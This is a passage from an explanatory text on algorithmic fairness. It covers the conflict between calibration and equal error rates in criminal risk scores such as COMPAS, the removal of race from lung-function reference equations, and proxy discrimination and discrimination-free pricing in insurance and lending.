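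Chouldechova showed that ProPublica's complaint and Northpointe's defence follow from the same arithmetic. Here a "positive" is a person labelled high risk, so a positive decision is now the unfavourable one. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positives who reoffend. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders labelled low risk.

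Take a group of N people with base rate p. Of the Np who reoffend, the tool labels Np(1 − FNR) high risk. For each of these true positives there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, by the definition of PPV. The number of false positives is also N(1 − p)FPR. Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by N(1 − p) gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose the PPV is 0.6 and the FNR is 0.35. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 50%, the tool correctly labels 325 of the 500 who reoffend as high risk and wrongly labels 217 of the 500 who do not. In a group of the same size with a base rate of 40%, it correctly labels 260 of the 400 who reoffend and wrongly labels 173 of the 600 who do not. The false positive rates are 43% and 29%. The last two rows of the table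 show what has to change in the second group to raise its false positive rate to 43%.

| Group | Base rate | PPV | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 50% | 60% | 35% | 43% |
| Second group, same PPV and false negatives | 40% | 60% | 35% | 29% |
| Second group, same error rates | 40% | 50% | 35% | 43% |
| Second group, same PPV and false positives | 40% | 60% | 2.5% | 43% |

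In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differed, an imperfect tool that met Northpointe's fairness standard could not also meet ProPublica's.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar theorem for scores without a cut-off. Three conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect: scores are calibrated within each group, reoffenders' average score is the same in both groups, and non-reoffenders' average score is the same in both groups.

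A short argument shows why. Let u be the average score of non-reoffenders and v that of reoffenders, the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p = (1 − p)u + pv, or p(1 − v) = (1 − p)u

For given values of u and v, only one base rate satisfies this equation, unless u = 0 and v = 1. In that case every non-reoffender scores 0 and every reoffender scores 1, which is perfect prediction.

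These theorems say when the conditions cannot all hold, but not how far a score must depart from them. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, supply that for any score that is calibrated in the population as a whole:

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × [P(A = a | Y = 1) − P(A = a | Y = 0)]

Imbalance is a weighted sum of the differences between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is a weighted sum of the differences between the groups' outcomes among people with the same score. For two equally large groups with base rates of 50% and 40%, the bracket is about 0.10. A change that doesn't affect accuracy can only exchange one kind of unfairness for the other. Halving the squared error halves the total. Because the terms have signs, the total can be small even when there are large gaps in opposite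 directions.

### Whether error rates measure unfairness

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a gap in false positive rates is poor evidence of discrimination, because the rate depends on everyone's risk as well as the standard a court applies. Suppose that detaining someone does half as much harm as a crime. A court that wants the least total harm should then detain people whose risk is at least 50%. The table applies this rule to two groups of 100 people whose risks the court knows exactly.

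| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 60% risk, all detained | 50 | 20 |
| People with a 20% risk, all released | 50 | 80 |
| Non-reoffenders detained | 20 | 8 |
| All non-reoffenders | 60 | 72 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |

People with the same risk receive the same treatment, but the false positive rate is three times as high in group a. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Discrimination would show in how the court treats people near the cut-off, but the error rate also includes people far from it. The false positive rate can also fall for bad reasons. If police arrested another 100 low-risk members of group a for minor offences and the court released them all, the group's rate would fall to 14%, even though the court had not released anyone it previously detained.

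Equalising false positive rates also has drawbacks. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk of violent rearrest in Broward County and took 25% as the best cut-off for both groups. Equalising the rates would require cut-offs of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (One sentence of their article swaps these numbers, but only this order fits their argument.) A court would then jail some white defendants who posed a lower risk than Black defendants it released. Since much violent crime happens between people who know each other, Black communities would bear much of the harm from the higher cut-off.

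Better data would not necessarily close the gap in false positive rates. The risk estimates ranked Black defendants about as accurately as white defendants, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.75. Corbett-Davies and Goel could equalise the false positive rates at a single cut-off by making the estimates for Black defendants less accurate, which lowered their AUC to 0.57.

Chouldechova's analysis of penalties illustrates how unequal false positive rates can lead to unequal punishment, even when the difference has a sound statistical explanation. If a high-risk label adds two years to a sentence, false positive rates of 43% and 29% mean that non-reoffenders in the group with the higher rate serve about three and a half months more on average. Corbett-Davies and Goel allow that detention may do more social harm in one group than another, which could justify separate cut-offs.

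Cofone and Khern-am-nuai challenge the way researchers measure the accuracy lost when a model is made fairer. They adjusted a model trained on the COMPAS data until it gave Black and other defendants favourable predictions at nearly equal rates. The number of Black defendants wrongly predicted to reoffend fell from 63 to 2, and the number wrongly predicted not to reoffend rose from 107 to 250. Among other defendants, the first kind of error fell from 27 to 1 and the second rose from 124 to 171. They argue that the apparent loss of accuracy, which would usually be taken to show that fairness endangers the public, may partly be the correction of a bias, because the data record arrests and not crimes.

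That argument weakens the case against fairness constraints but does not establish that they have no drawbacks. The adjusted model labelled 204 fewer Black defendants high risk, and 143 more of those it did not label high risk were rearrested. Whether this harmed anyone depends on how many of the arrests followed real and serious crimes, which we cannot tell from the data. Fogliato and colleagues' findings also make it risky to assume that arrests exaggerate violent offending by Black people.

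### Calibration or equal errors

Philosophers have argued for both sides. In 2021 Brian Hedden defended calibration with an example about coins. People with coins of known bias go into two rooms, and a forecaster predicts heads for each coin that is more likely to land heads than tails. The forecaster uses only the bias of each coin, so the forecasts seem fair to everybody. Yet if the rooms contain different mixtures of coins, the forecasts can violate all the usual group criteria except calibration within groups. Hedden concludes that the other criteria are not necessary for fairness.

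The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argued in 2020 that predictive values bear on what a court should believe about a person, while error rates bear on what it should do. Since a court acts on its beliefs, she treats a gap in error rates as a sign of possible unfairness, though not as proof. The coin example doesn't fully answer her, because predicting a coin flip doesn't send anyone to prison, and a coin's bias doesn't come from how anyone was treated in the past.

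Elzayn and Goldin give the moral reasons for each standard. Without calibration, the same score means different risks in different groups, which gives a decision-maker a motive to treat the groups differently. Without balance, people with the same outcome receive different scores. The problem with the second reason is that a judge must decide before anyone knows a defendant's outcome.

Researchers have recently proposed compromises. Wu and colleagues would minimise a weighted sum of errors while keeping the groups' false negative rates within a small tolerance of each other, perhaps five percentage points. To set the weights, a court must state how much worse it considers one kind of error than the other. Applying one cut-off to a calibrated score need not produce equal predictive values, which is a gap in Northpointe's position. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) addresses this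 gap with a method for making decisions that do have equal predictive values. If the scores are off by up to three percentage points, the groups' predictive values differ by at most six.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends choosing the fairness criterion by use: equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a score that a doctor interprets. COMPAS doesn't fit neatly into one of these uses, because a judge interprets the score, as a doctor would, and may also send someone to prison partly because of it.

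## Lung function with and without race in the reference values

Doctors interpret a breathing test by comparing the result with what they would expect from a healthy person. For years, the expected result often depended on the patient's race as well as age, sex and height. In 2023, the American Thoracic Society (ATS) recommended leaving race out, and its European counterpart endorsed the change.

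In the test, spirometry, a patient takes a deep breath and blows hard into a machine. It records the volume of air that comes out in the first second (FEV₁) and the total volume (FVC). Taller people have larger lungs, and volumes decline with age, so a number of litres means little by itself. A reference equation supplies M, the median volume among healthy people who resemble the patient. The patient's own volume V then becomes a z-score:

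z = [(V/M)^L − 1] / (L × S)

S describes how widely healthy people's volumes spread around the median, and L corrects for skew. If L = 1, z is the number of standard deviations between V and M. By convention, a result is below normal if it falls among the lowest 5% for healthy people, a z-score below about −1.64. Doctors also use V as a percentage of M, the predicted volume.

*Race and Ethnicity in Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, the ATS statement by Bhakta, Bime and colleagues (2023), gives the example of a 40-year-old man, six feet tall, with an FEV₁ of 3.50 litres. The z-scores in the table are approximate and assume no skew.

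| Reference equation | Predicted FEV₁ | Lower limit of normal | Percentage of predicted | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4.50 L | 3.56 L | 78% | −1.75 |
| African American | 3.84 L | 2.95 L | 91% | −0.63 |

The same test result is abnormal by one equation and normal by the other. The choice of equation can affect whether he gets a diagnosis, how severe his doctor considers his condition, and whether he qualifies for lung surgery, a disability payment or a job as a firefighter. It matters less for detecting blocked airways, because doctors use the ratio of FEV₁ to FVC for that, and this ratio varies little by race.

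### From separate references to an average

Samuel Cartwright, a pro-slavery plantation doctor, made the first spirometry measurements by race in the nineteenth century and claimed that Black people's lungs had a 20% "deficiency". Later adjustments had other motives. In 1974 Charles Rossiter and Hans Weill proposed a correction of 13.2% after studying asbestos workers in Louisiana. They ruled out social causes, arguing that the Black and white workers lived and worked in similar conditions. In 1978 a US safety rule for the cotton industry proposed a 15% adjustment so that lung tests would not keep Black applicants out of jobs.

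The Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI) published equations in 2012 for four groups (white, African American, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian), with an average of the four for everyone else. The data came from 74,187 healthy people, of whom 57,395 were white and 3,545 African American. The replacement equations, GLI-Global, use the same data but require only age, sex and height. To keep white participants from dominating the result, the developers weighted the data so that each of the four groups counts equally, and one African American participant counts about 16 times as much as one white participant.

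Bhakta and colleagues justify the change by arguing that racial categories are inconsistent and poor indicators of biology, and that treating smaller lung volumes as normal for Black patients may hide damage from polluted air, childhood infections or premature birth, and so delay treatment. But the workshop behind the statement did not agree unanimously, and Bhakta and colleagues describe GLI-Global as "a race composite and not truly race agnostic".

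### The assumption inside the average

Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, work out what that composite assumes. They write a person's lung volume as

V = V* − D

where V* is the volume the person would have had without harmful social and environmental exposures, and D is the volume lost to them. Healthy Black adults have smaller measured volumes on average than white adults of the same age, sex and height. Part of this gap may reflect differences in V*, such as body proportions, and part may reflect differences in D. The share due to exposure is

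φ = (average D in the Black group − average D in the white group) / gap in average V

If φ is 0, exposure accounts for none of the gap, and the African American reference describes what a Black patient's lungs should do. If φ is 1, exposure accounts for all of it, and the White reference is the right standard. A reference somewhere between the two behaves as if φ were

(M from GLI-Global − M for African Americans) / (M for white people − M for African Americans)

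Adibi and Sadatsafavi estimated this number from a US health survey that included 2,089 Black adults. They moved each Black participant's prediction step by step from the African American value towards the white one, and found that the z-scores best matched those from GLI-Global at 62% of the way. For Asian adults, the best match was at 39%.

These shares far exceed what exposure seems to explain. In an earlier study, Adibi, Sadatsafavi and others attributed 26.3% of the Black–white gap in FEV₁ and 6.6% of the Asian–white gap to social factors. If the man in the example were Black and the averages applied to him, GLI-Global would predict about 4.25 litres, and a reference that corrected only for the estimated exposure would predict 4.01. His 3.50 litres would be 82% of the first prediction and 87% of the second.

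The figure of 26.3% is also uncertain. Bhakta and colleagues cite a review in which socioeconomic factors explained between 2% and 43% of the gap in FEV₁, depending on the study. These estimates include only the exposures researchers measured, and a survey of adults records little about the air they breathed as children. The true share could be well above 26.3%, but the 62% comes from giving four groups equal weight, not from evidence about that share. An equal mixture of only Black and white participants would have put the reference about halfway between the two groups, and adding another group with small average lung volumes would lower it, even though Black patients' past exposures would be the same.

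The equation without race therefore still makes an assumption about race, because any single reference must be above, at or below each group's average. The averaged reference also lowers the standard for white patients, whose predicted volume is now below what healthy white people typically produce. Greater exposure among Black people could justify a higher standard for Black patients, but not a lower one for white patients.

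### Equal scores or equal prognosis

In most of the models in earlier sections, withholding race makes the score depend less on it. The opposite happens in spirometry, because the score is the patient's measured volume divided by the volume the equation predicts. GLI-Global predicts the same volume for a Black and a white patient of the same age, sex and height. If healthy Black patients exhale less air on average, dividing by a shared prediction gives them lower scores. The race-specific equations remove the difference between groups, so that z-scores have the same distribution in each group.

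| Score | Same distribution among healthy people of each race (statistical parity) | Same prognosis at the same score (sufficiency) |
|---|---|---|
| Volume in litres | No | Roughly |
| z-score from GLI-2012 (race-specific) | Yes | No |
| z-score from GLI-Global (race-averaged) | No | Roughly |

The last column is based on studies of later health outcomes. In 2012 Peter Burney and Richard Hooper found that Black and white Americans with the same FVC in litres had the same risk of death. Another study found that higher mortality among Black participants in a national survey disappeared after adjustment for FVC. If the risk of death tracks FVC in litres, a race-specific score hides some of that risk. In the example, a z-score of 0 would mean 4.50 litres for a white man and 3.84 for a Black man, who would have a higher risk of death.

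No score can have both properties if the groups' overall risks differ. Suppose that the score s is distributed in the same way in every group, and that each score carries the same risk. Then for any group a,

P(Y = 1 | A = a) = Σₛ P(Y = 1 | s) · P(s)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on a, so every group must have the same overall risk. This is related to, but simpler than, the conflict between calibration and equal error rates in criminal risk scores.

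The sufficiency criterion doesn't determine which shared reference to use. For people of the same age, sex and height, any single equation converts litres to scores in the same way. If equal volumes carry equal risk across groups, then equal scores do too, whether the reference is based on white people, African Americans or an average across groups. The outcome studies therefore support using a common standard, but not GLI-Global in particular.

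Adibi and Sadatsafavi credit these doctors with finding sufficiency before machine learning researchers formalised it, although Cleary had applied much the same rule to college admissions tests in 1966. Researchers in the two fields rarely cite each other. None of seven medical society documents on race in clinical equations cited research on algorithmic fairness, and only 1.3% of the citations in three years of papers at a leading fairness conference were to medical journals.

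### Jobs, compensation and treatment

An employer who wants to screen out lung disease has a reason to prefer race-specific scores, because they put 5% of healthy people in each group below the limit. If the employer held everyone to the White limit of 3.56 litres, about 30% of healthy Black men of the age and height in the example would fail. GLI-Global has a smaller effect in the same direction. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) reports projections that GLI-Global would disqualify more Black adults and fewer White adults from jobs such as firefighting.

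This argument assumes the employer is looking for disease. If a job required a certain volume of air, a healthy person with small lungs might be less able to do it, and litres would be the relevant measure. Bhakta and colleagues say nobody has the data to tell whether Black workers' lower average lung volumes increase their occupational risk. They suggest other tests for applicants near the limit, and a baseline measurement before work starts so that doctors can compare each worker's later results with it.

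A low score helps workers who claim compensation. Race-specific references make a Black worker's damaged lungs look closer to normal, which can cost the worker a payment. Horsfall and colleagues cite an estimate that dropping race from the references would double Black adults' eligibility for impairment compensation and reduce white adults' eligibility by a quarter. The American Medical Association has since changed its guides to rating impairment after a team of doctors argued against using race in lung tests, according to Mass General Brigham's *Efforts Underway to End Race-Based Lung Function Assessments*. If employers kept race-specific scores while compensation schemes dropped them, the same lung volume could count as normal for hiring and as impaired for a claim.

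The case for sufficiency in clinical care is that doctors want a given score to mean the same risk in every group. Records from one hospital give this argument some support. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (2025) followed patients whom the race-specific equation and the race-neutral one, GLI-Global, classified differently. Black patients who were abnormal only by GLI-Global had later FEV₁ trajectories similar to those of Black patients who were abnormal by both equations. White patients whom GLI-Global moved into the normal range resembled those who were normal by both.

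However, a lower score doesn't always bring more care. Surgeons remove part of a lung to treat cancer only if they think the patient can breathe well enough afterwards. Horsfall and colleagues report that when researchers gave American surgeons hypothetical cases, switching to race-neutral results reduced referrals of Black patients for surgery from 79% to 53%. If lung volume predicts complications equally well in both groups, some of those operations would have been too dangerous. If it doesn't, the race-neutral reference could deny Black patients a cure. Bhakta and colleagues found no data on which is the case.

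### A bad equation that predicts death well

Reference equations are hard to test because they predict how much air a person with damaged lungs would blow out if those lungs were healthy, which nobody can observe. Testing an equation on healthy volunteers isn't enough, because a race-averaged equation misses each group's average by design. Researchers have therefore checked whether scores based on the equations predict illness and death.

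Adibi and Sadatsafavi tried this check on an equation they knew to be wrong, which predicts the same FEV₁ for everybody regardless of age, sex or height. They used AUC to measure how well each score ranked survey participants by risk, including only those who had smoked or had respiratory symptoms or disease.

| Outcome | GLI-2012 | GLI-Global | Same prediction for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 10 years | 0.604 | 0.640 | 0.787 |
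| Death within 30 years | 0.568 | 0.592 | 0.747 |
| Overnight hospital stay in the past year | 0.560 | 0.568 | 0.597 |
| Breathlessness on exertion | 0.643 | 0.649 | 0.653 |
| Wheezing in the past year | 0.599 | 0.605 | 0.597 |

If the same predicted value is used for everybody, the score is just the volume in litres. Older people blow out less air and die sooner, so this score's advantage in predicting death comes largely from reflecting age. The advantage nearly disappears for breathlessness and wheezing. The score would also label many healthy old people as ill.

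The same effect may explain part of GLI-Global's smaller lead over GLI-2012 in predicting death. GLI-Global scores contain some information about race, and Black participants may have died earlier for reasons largely unrelated to their lungs. The finding that people with equal lung volumes have equal mortality is open to the same doubt, since a low volume could accompany poverty or poor medical care without causing the deaths. Bhakta and colleagues acknowledge that these studies do not establish a causal link.

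### What race stood in for

Another approach is to measure whatever race was standing in for. Shah, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations*, predicted FVC in healthy people aged 40 to 80 who had never smoked. They trained their models on UK Biobank, a large British health database, and tested them on other people in it and on 3,367 Americans. Starting with age, sex and height, they added one feature at a time, and at each step compared the model with a version that also included race. The table shows how much including race reduced the average error for Black participants.

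| Features besides race | UK Biobank | US survey |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and height | 47.4% | 29.5% |
| + sitting height | 42.6% | 20.5% |
| + waist circumference | 40.3% | 0.9% |
| + immigration status | 24.8% | 10.7% |

Sitting height indicates the length of the trunk, which holds the lungs. In the US survey, Black and white participants had almost the same average standing height, 167.1 and 166.7 centimetres, but Black participants were 2.3 centimetres shorter when seated. A model that knows only standing height overestimates the size of their chests, and race partly corrects for this. Once the model has sitting height and waist circumference, race adds almost nothing in the American data. (Some of the American sitting heights were estimates from a model that itself used race, so this result may flatter the body measurements.)

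Immigration status may reduce the contribution of race in UK Biobank simply because it identifies race, which would make using it a form of group inference. In that dataset, 70% of Black and 89% of Asian participants were immigrants, compared with 4% of white participants. By these figures, about half of the immigrants were not white, compared with fewer than 2% of everyone else. The American results are consistent with this explanation. Hispanic participants, 62% of whom were immigrants, had lung volumes close to those of white participants of the same height. Adding immigration status to the model trained in Britain raised its average error for Hispanic participants from 0.38 to 0.55 litres.

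Including race also did not improve accuracy consistently across countries. It nearly halved the error for Asian participants in Britain but increased it for those in the American survey, where "Asian" covers a different mix of people. Adding sitting height and waist circumference instead of race was more consistent, reducing the error for Black participants by 13% in Britain and 24% in the United States.

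Shah and colleagues found that current exposures, such as smoke at home, explained almost none of the racial differences. They suggest that lifetime exposure, especially in childhood, may matter more. They also note that body measurements may reflect early conditions. If poor nutrition in childhood stunts the trunk, an equation that uses sitting height will classify the resulting small lungs as normal, much as the race-specific equation did. Waist circumference raises a similar problem because it changes during adulthood and can reflect poor health.

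These errors are all measured from the volumes that apparently healthy people exhaled. They do not measure how far anyone's lungs fall short of what they could have been, so we cannot infer φ from greater accuracy.

### Where medicine dropped race and where it kept it

Spirometry is one of at least 42 clinical calculators that have used race or ethnicity. Kidney specialists stopped adjusting for race in 2021. They estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The old equation raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16%, on the theory that they had more muscle and so produced more creatinine. Horsfall and colleagues write that this made Black patients' kidneys look healthier, which delayed diagnosis and access to transplants. Medical societies have also removed race from equations for cardiovascular risk and for the chance of a vaginal birth after a caesarean.

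The Society of Thoracic Surgeons refused to remove race from its surgical risk models, and the International Osteoporosis Foundation refused to remove it from FRAX, a calculator for the risk of broken bones. Both argued that removing race would reduce accuracy too much and that underserved groups would be harmed by the loss, a concern that also arose for Black patients in the study of family cancer history. Their position is easier to test than a claim about lung references because surgical deaths and fractures are observable outcomes.

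The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality concluded in 2024 that the benefits and risks of removing race depend on the clinical context. A panel of 14 experts distinguished two uses. When a doctor and a patient decide together, for instance about a biopsy, the main concern is whether predictions are equally accurate for each group. When a score is used to ration something scarce, such as organs for transplant, accurate predictions can still produce an unfair distribution.

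### What patients and doctors prefer

Medical societies made most of these changes without asking patients. In January 2026 Adibi, Sadatsafavi and others surveyed 994 adults in 43 countries for *Multinational Public Opinion on Race, Ethnicity, and Algorithmic Reform in Medicine*, with roughly equal numbers from ten racial and ethnic groups. For spirometry, 40% preferred the race-specific equations and 28% the race-averaged ones. 12.8% agreed that doctors should never use race in clinical decisions, while 87.9% were comfortable with its use if a clinician explained the reason. The results were similar among people who reported experiencing racism in healthcare.

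Lung specialists lean the other way. *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation* (Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports a US survey in which 64% of the 66 specialists who responded recommended race-averaged equations and 9% recommended race-specific ones. Neither survey is representative, because the patients were volunteers on a paid online platform, with a median age of 32, and nearly all of the doctors worked at academic hospitals. But a nationally representative survey of 1,750 US adults also found that about 80% wanted their doctor to use all available information, including race.

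In the multinational survey, between 22% and 43% of respondents, depending on the equation, said that the equation's racial and ethnic groups did not represent them well. Even so, 75% were comfortable with race or ethnicity as a predictor in a hypothetical cancer calculator, while only 47% were comfortable with postcode, a common substitute. Reformers who replace race with a measure of neighbourhood deprivation may therefore be choosing a feature that patients trust less.

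## Postcodes and car types in lending and insurance prices

Suppose that men cost a car insurer 100 a year on average and women 80, whatever they drive, and that half of its customers are men. Sports cars make up 20% of the cars, and men drive 90% of them. An insurer that ignores sex will still charge more for a sports car. By the mixture formula from the first section, its price for one is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 80 = 98. Men drive 40% of the other cars, so the price for those is 88. The difference of 10 arises entirely because sports car drivers are more likely to be men.

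Many people would call the sports car a proxy for sex, but writers disagree about what makes it one. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, distinguishes two uses of the word. "Postcode is a proxy for race" describes a correlation, while "the model uses postcode as a proxy for race" describes what the model does. Correlation alone is a poor definition, because almost every feature correlates with race or sex to some degree. Stricter definitions add a condition about the outcome or the model.

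### Statistical definitions of a proxy

The law professors Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz add a condition about the outcome. On their account, which Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, explains and criticises, a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected attribute. In symbols, E[Y | X] varies with X, but

E[Y | X, A] = E[Y | A]

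Their example is a life insurer that is not allowed to use genetic information. Its model uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership predicts claims only because members tend to carry the gene, so it would not improve predictions for people whose genes the insurer already knew. The sports car also meets this definition, because it has no predictive value among men alone or among women alone.

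In Hellman's counterexample, a bank doesn't know applicants' race and uses their postcodes to predict repayment. Postcodes also correlate with wealth and income, so they still predict repayment after the bank controls for race, and they aren't proxies under the definition. Yet the bank turns away a disproportionate number of Black and Latino applicants. Suppose 95% of borrowers repay in a rich area and 80% in a poor one, whatever their race, and 60% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants live in the poor area. A bank that requires a 90% chance of repayment then rejects 60% of Black applicants and 20% of white ones. It makes no inference about race, because race makes no difference to repayment within either area. Under accounts of proxies based on history, the postcode can still be one.

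The word "only" also makes the definition all-or-nothing. Suppose a sports car adds 30 to the cost of insuring any driver. Car type then predicts costs within each sex, so it is no longer a proxy by this definition. But the blind insurer charges 128 for a sports car and 88 for other cars, a difference of 40. The car itself accounts for 30 of that, and the other 10 comes from the same inference about sex as before.

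Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, look inside the model instead. They search for an intermediate calculation that is strongly associated with the protected attribute and influences the output, meaning that the output can change when the result of the calculation changes and everything else stays fixed. They illustrate this with a bank in a place that has two mostly white postcodes and two mostly Black ones:

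- If the bank lends only in the white postcodes, it uses a proxy for race.
- If it lends in one white and one Black postcode, it doesn't, because the calculation it performs on the postcode doesn't reveal race.
- A bank can also hide its use of race by offering loans to people who are unlikely to accept them. It might approve keen applicants from white postcodes and indifferent ones from Black postcodes. If half of each group is keen, it approves both groups equally often.

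An auditor who compares approval rates by race would find nothing wrong with the last bank. Datta and colleagues prove that no satisfactory definition of proxy use can rest on a model's inputs and outputs alone, so their test needs access to the model's code. People must then judge whether each use of a proxy is acceptable, for instance because the business needs it. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) extends the method to linear regression and similarly allows for business necessity.

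The strict form of this definition requires the association to hold in both directions, so the attribute must also predict the result of the calculation. Without this requirement, most models with many inputs would count as using proxies, since the inputs together often reveal a person's race. But the requirement works poorly for the support group. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 applicants carry the gene, and that 18 of the group's 20 members are carriers. Membership raises the chance of carrying the gene from 5% to 90%, but carrying the gene hardly predicts membership, because 482 of the 500 carriers are not members.

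Features can also reveal a protected attribute only in combination. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made*, found no single women seeking car loans in a dataset of German loan applicants. In that dataset, being single and wanting a car loan together imply that an applicant is male, so an approval based on both facts applies only to men. Sonna and Grastien call a feature a proxy if, in some context, learning its value reveals the protected attribute. This standard is fragile because a single woman with a car loan would disprove the rule, which may only reflect who is missing from the data.

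### Taking the inference out of the price

An insurer can keep a useful feature and still stop it from revealing the protected attribute. The blind price weights each group's expected cost by P(A = a | X = x), the group's share of the people with that feature. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, replace this with the group's share of all customers:

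h(x) = Σₐ P(A = a) · E[Y | X = x, A = a]

Two people with the same features pay the same price, so the price doesn't use sex directly. The weights are the same for every x, so the features can't act as evidence of sex either. In the original example, both kinds of car cost 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 80 = 90. The table adds two variations. In both, other cars still cost 100 for men and 80 for women.

| Effect of a sports car on costs | Cost of a sports car, men / women | Blind price, sports / other | Adjusted price, sports / other |
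|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 80 | 98 / 88 | 90 / 90 |
| Adds 30 for everyone | 130 / 110 | 128 / 88 | 120 / 90 |
| Adds 40 for men only | 140 / 80 | 134 / 88 | 110 / 90 |

In the second row, the adjusted prices differ by 30, which is the amount the sports car adds to costs. An insurer that dropped car type from its model would lose that information.

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024), in *What is fair?*, turn the idea into a test. A price avoids proxy discrimination if it would stay the same when only the link between the features and the protected attribute changed. Suppose more women took up sports cars, until women drove half of them. The blind price of a sports car in the first row would fall from 98 to 90, although nobody had become a safer driver, while the adjusted price would stay the same.

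The 2022 article includes an invented health insurer whose female customers claim more often than its male customers. Women make up 45% of its customers but 85% of its smokers. The blind model predicts 0.229 claims a year for smokers and 0.176 for non-smokers, and the adjusted model predicts 0.200 and 0.184. About 70% of the blind surcharge for smoking is therefore a surcharge for being a woman. If women smoked less than men, the blind model would understate the effect of smoking, and the adjustment would increase the surcharge.

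To calculate this price, the insurer must estimate costs separately for men and women, so it needs to know the sex of past customers, though not that of a person asking for a quote. Lindholm and colleagues note that data on protected characteristics are often incomplete, especially for ethnicity. The insurer also needs past customers of both sexes at every combination of feature values. If one feature is the type of college a customer attended, the insurer can't observe what men who went to a girls' college would cost. It could give men no weight in the formula, but if other customers went to boys' colleges, no choice of weights works. The insurer would then have to drop the feature or assume, without being able to check, that the difference in cost between the sexes is the same for every type of college.

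### Who pays too much after the adjustment

The adjusted price does not guarantee statistical parity. In the second row of the table, 36% of men and 4% of women drive sports cars, so men pay 100.8 on average and women 91.2. This gap of 9.6 is smaller than the 12.8 under blind pricing, but the adjustment doesn't always narrow the gap. In a simulation in the 2024 article, the adjusted prices produced the largest gap between the sexes when sex and age were strongly correlated.

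Parity would also create a practical problem for insurers. As Lindholm and colleagues point out, whether an insurer's prices satisfy parity depends on who its customers are. One insurer might have to ignore car type because its male customers like sports cars, while a competitor with different customers could keep using it.

A more serious weakness appears when the feature means different things in different groups. In the third row, a sports car adds to the cost only if a man drives it. The adjusted price of 110 is 30 too low for men who drive one and 30 too high for women who do. Because most sports car drivers are men, the insurer also loses money, collecting 94 per customer when the average cost is 97.2. It can break even by raising the weight on men's costs from 50% to 61%, but the price for a sports car is then about 117, which is still too low for men and too high for women.

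The 2024 simulation shows a similar problem in health insurance. Women aged 20 to 40 have higher costs because of possible pregnancy. At age 30, a woman costs 50 on average and a man 20. Younger customers are more often women, so the blind price at that age is about 42. The adjusted price is 35. Over all customers, the average squared error is 100 for prices that use both age and sex, 197 for blind prices and 218 for adjusted prices.

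No single price can be right for two people whose expected costs differ, so it may be better to measure what causes the difference. If recordings of how people drive explain why men cost insurers more, sex adds nothing to the prediction, and a price set without using sex no longer involves inferring it.

### How regulators test prices

US regulators have proposed tests for whether insurers' features act as proxies. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, describe a draft rule for life insurance that Colorado published in 2023. Under the draft, the insurer fits one regression without race and another with it. If adding race changes the coefficient of a non-traditional feature, that counts as evidence that the feature may contribute to unfair discrimination. Insurers that don't know customers' race estimate it from their names and addresses. New York's January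 2024 proposal, finalised that July, asked insurers to identify the features that drive differences between groups. Huang and Hooker think the same coefficient test would work for this.

When the outcome is claims costs, the test works well on the sports car. Adding sex to the regression lowers the car's coefficient from 10 to 0 in the first row of the table and from 40 to 30 in the second. The drop of 10 is exactly the part of the coefficient that comes from inferring the driver's sex, which Prince and Schwarcz's definition misses in the second row. In 2007, the Federal Trade Commission used the same logic on claims costs to study whether credit-based insurance scores stood in for race.

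The test can fail if the outcome is the insurer's own price. In this example, a blind insurer's prices depend only on the car, so the coefficient is 10 whether or not the regression includes sex. The auditor would find no shift, even though the whole difference in price comes from inference.

Du Preez and colleagues proposed a different method in 2024, which trains a model to predict the protected attribute from the other features. Someone who knows only the type of car can guess the driver's sex correctly 66% of the time. This shows that sex can be inferred from car type to some degree, but the figure would be the same even if men and women cost the same to insure and the inference had no effect on prices.

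Colorado's draft also compares prices between racial groups directly, with or without controls for approved risk factors. An insurer fails if the difference is statistically significant and exceeds 5% of the average premium. For approval rates, the limit is five percentage points.

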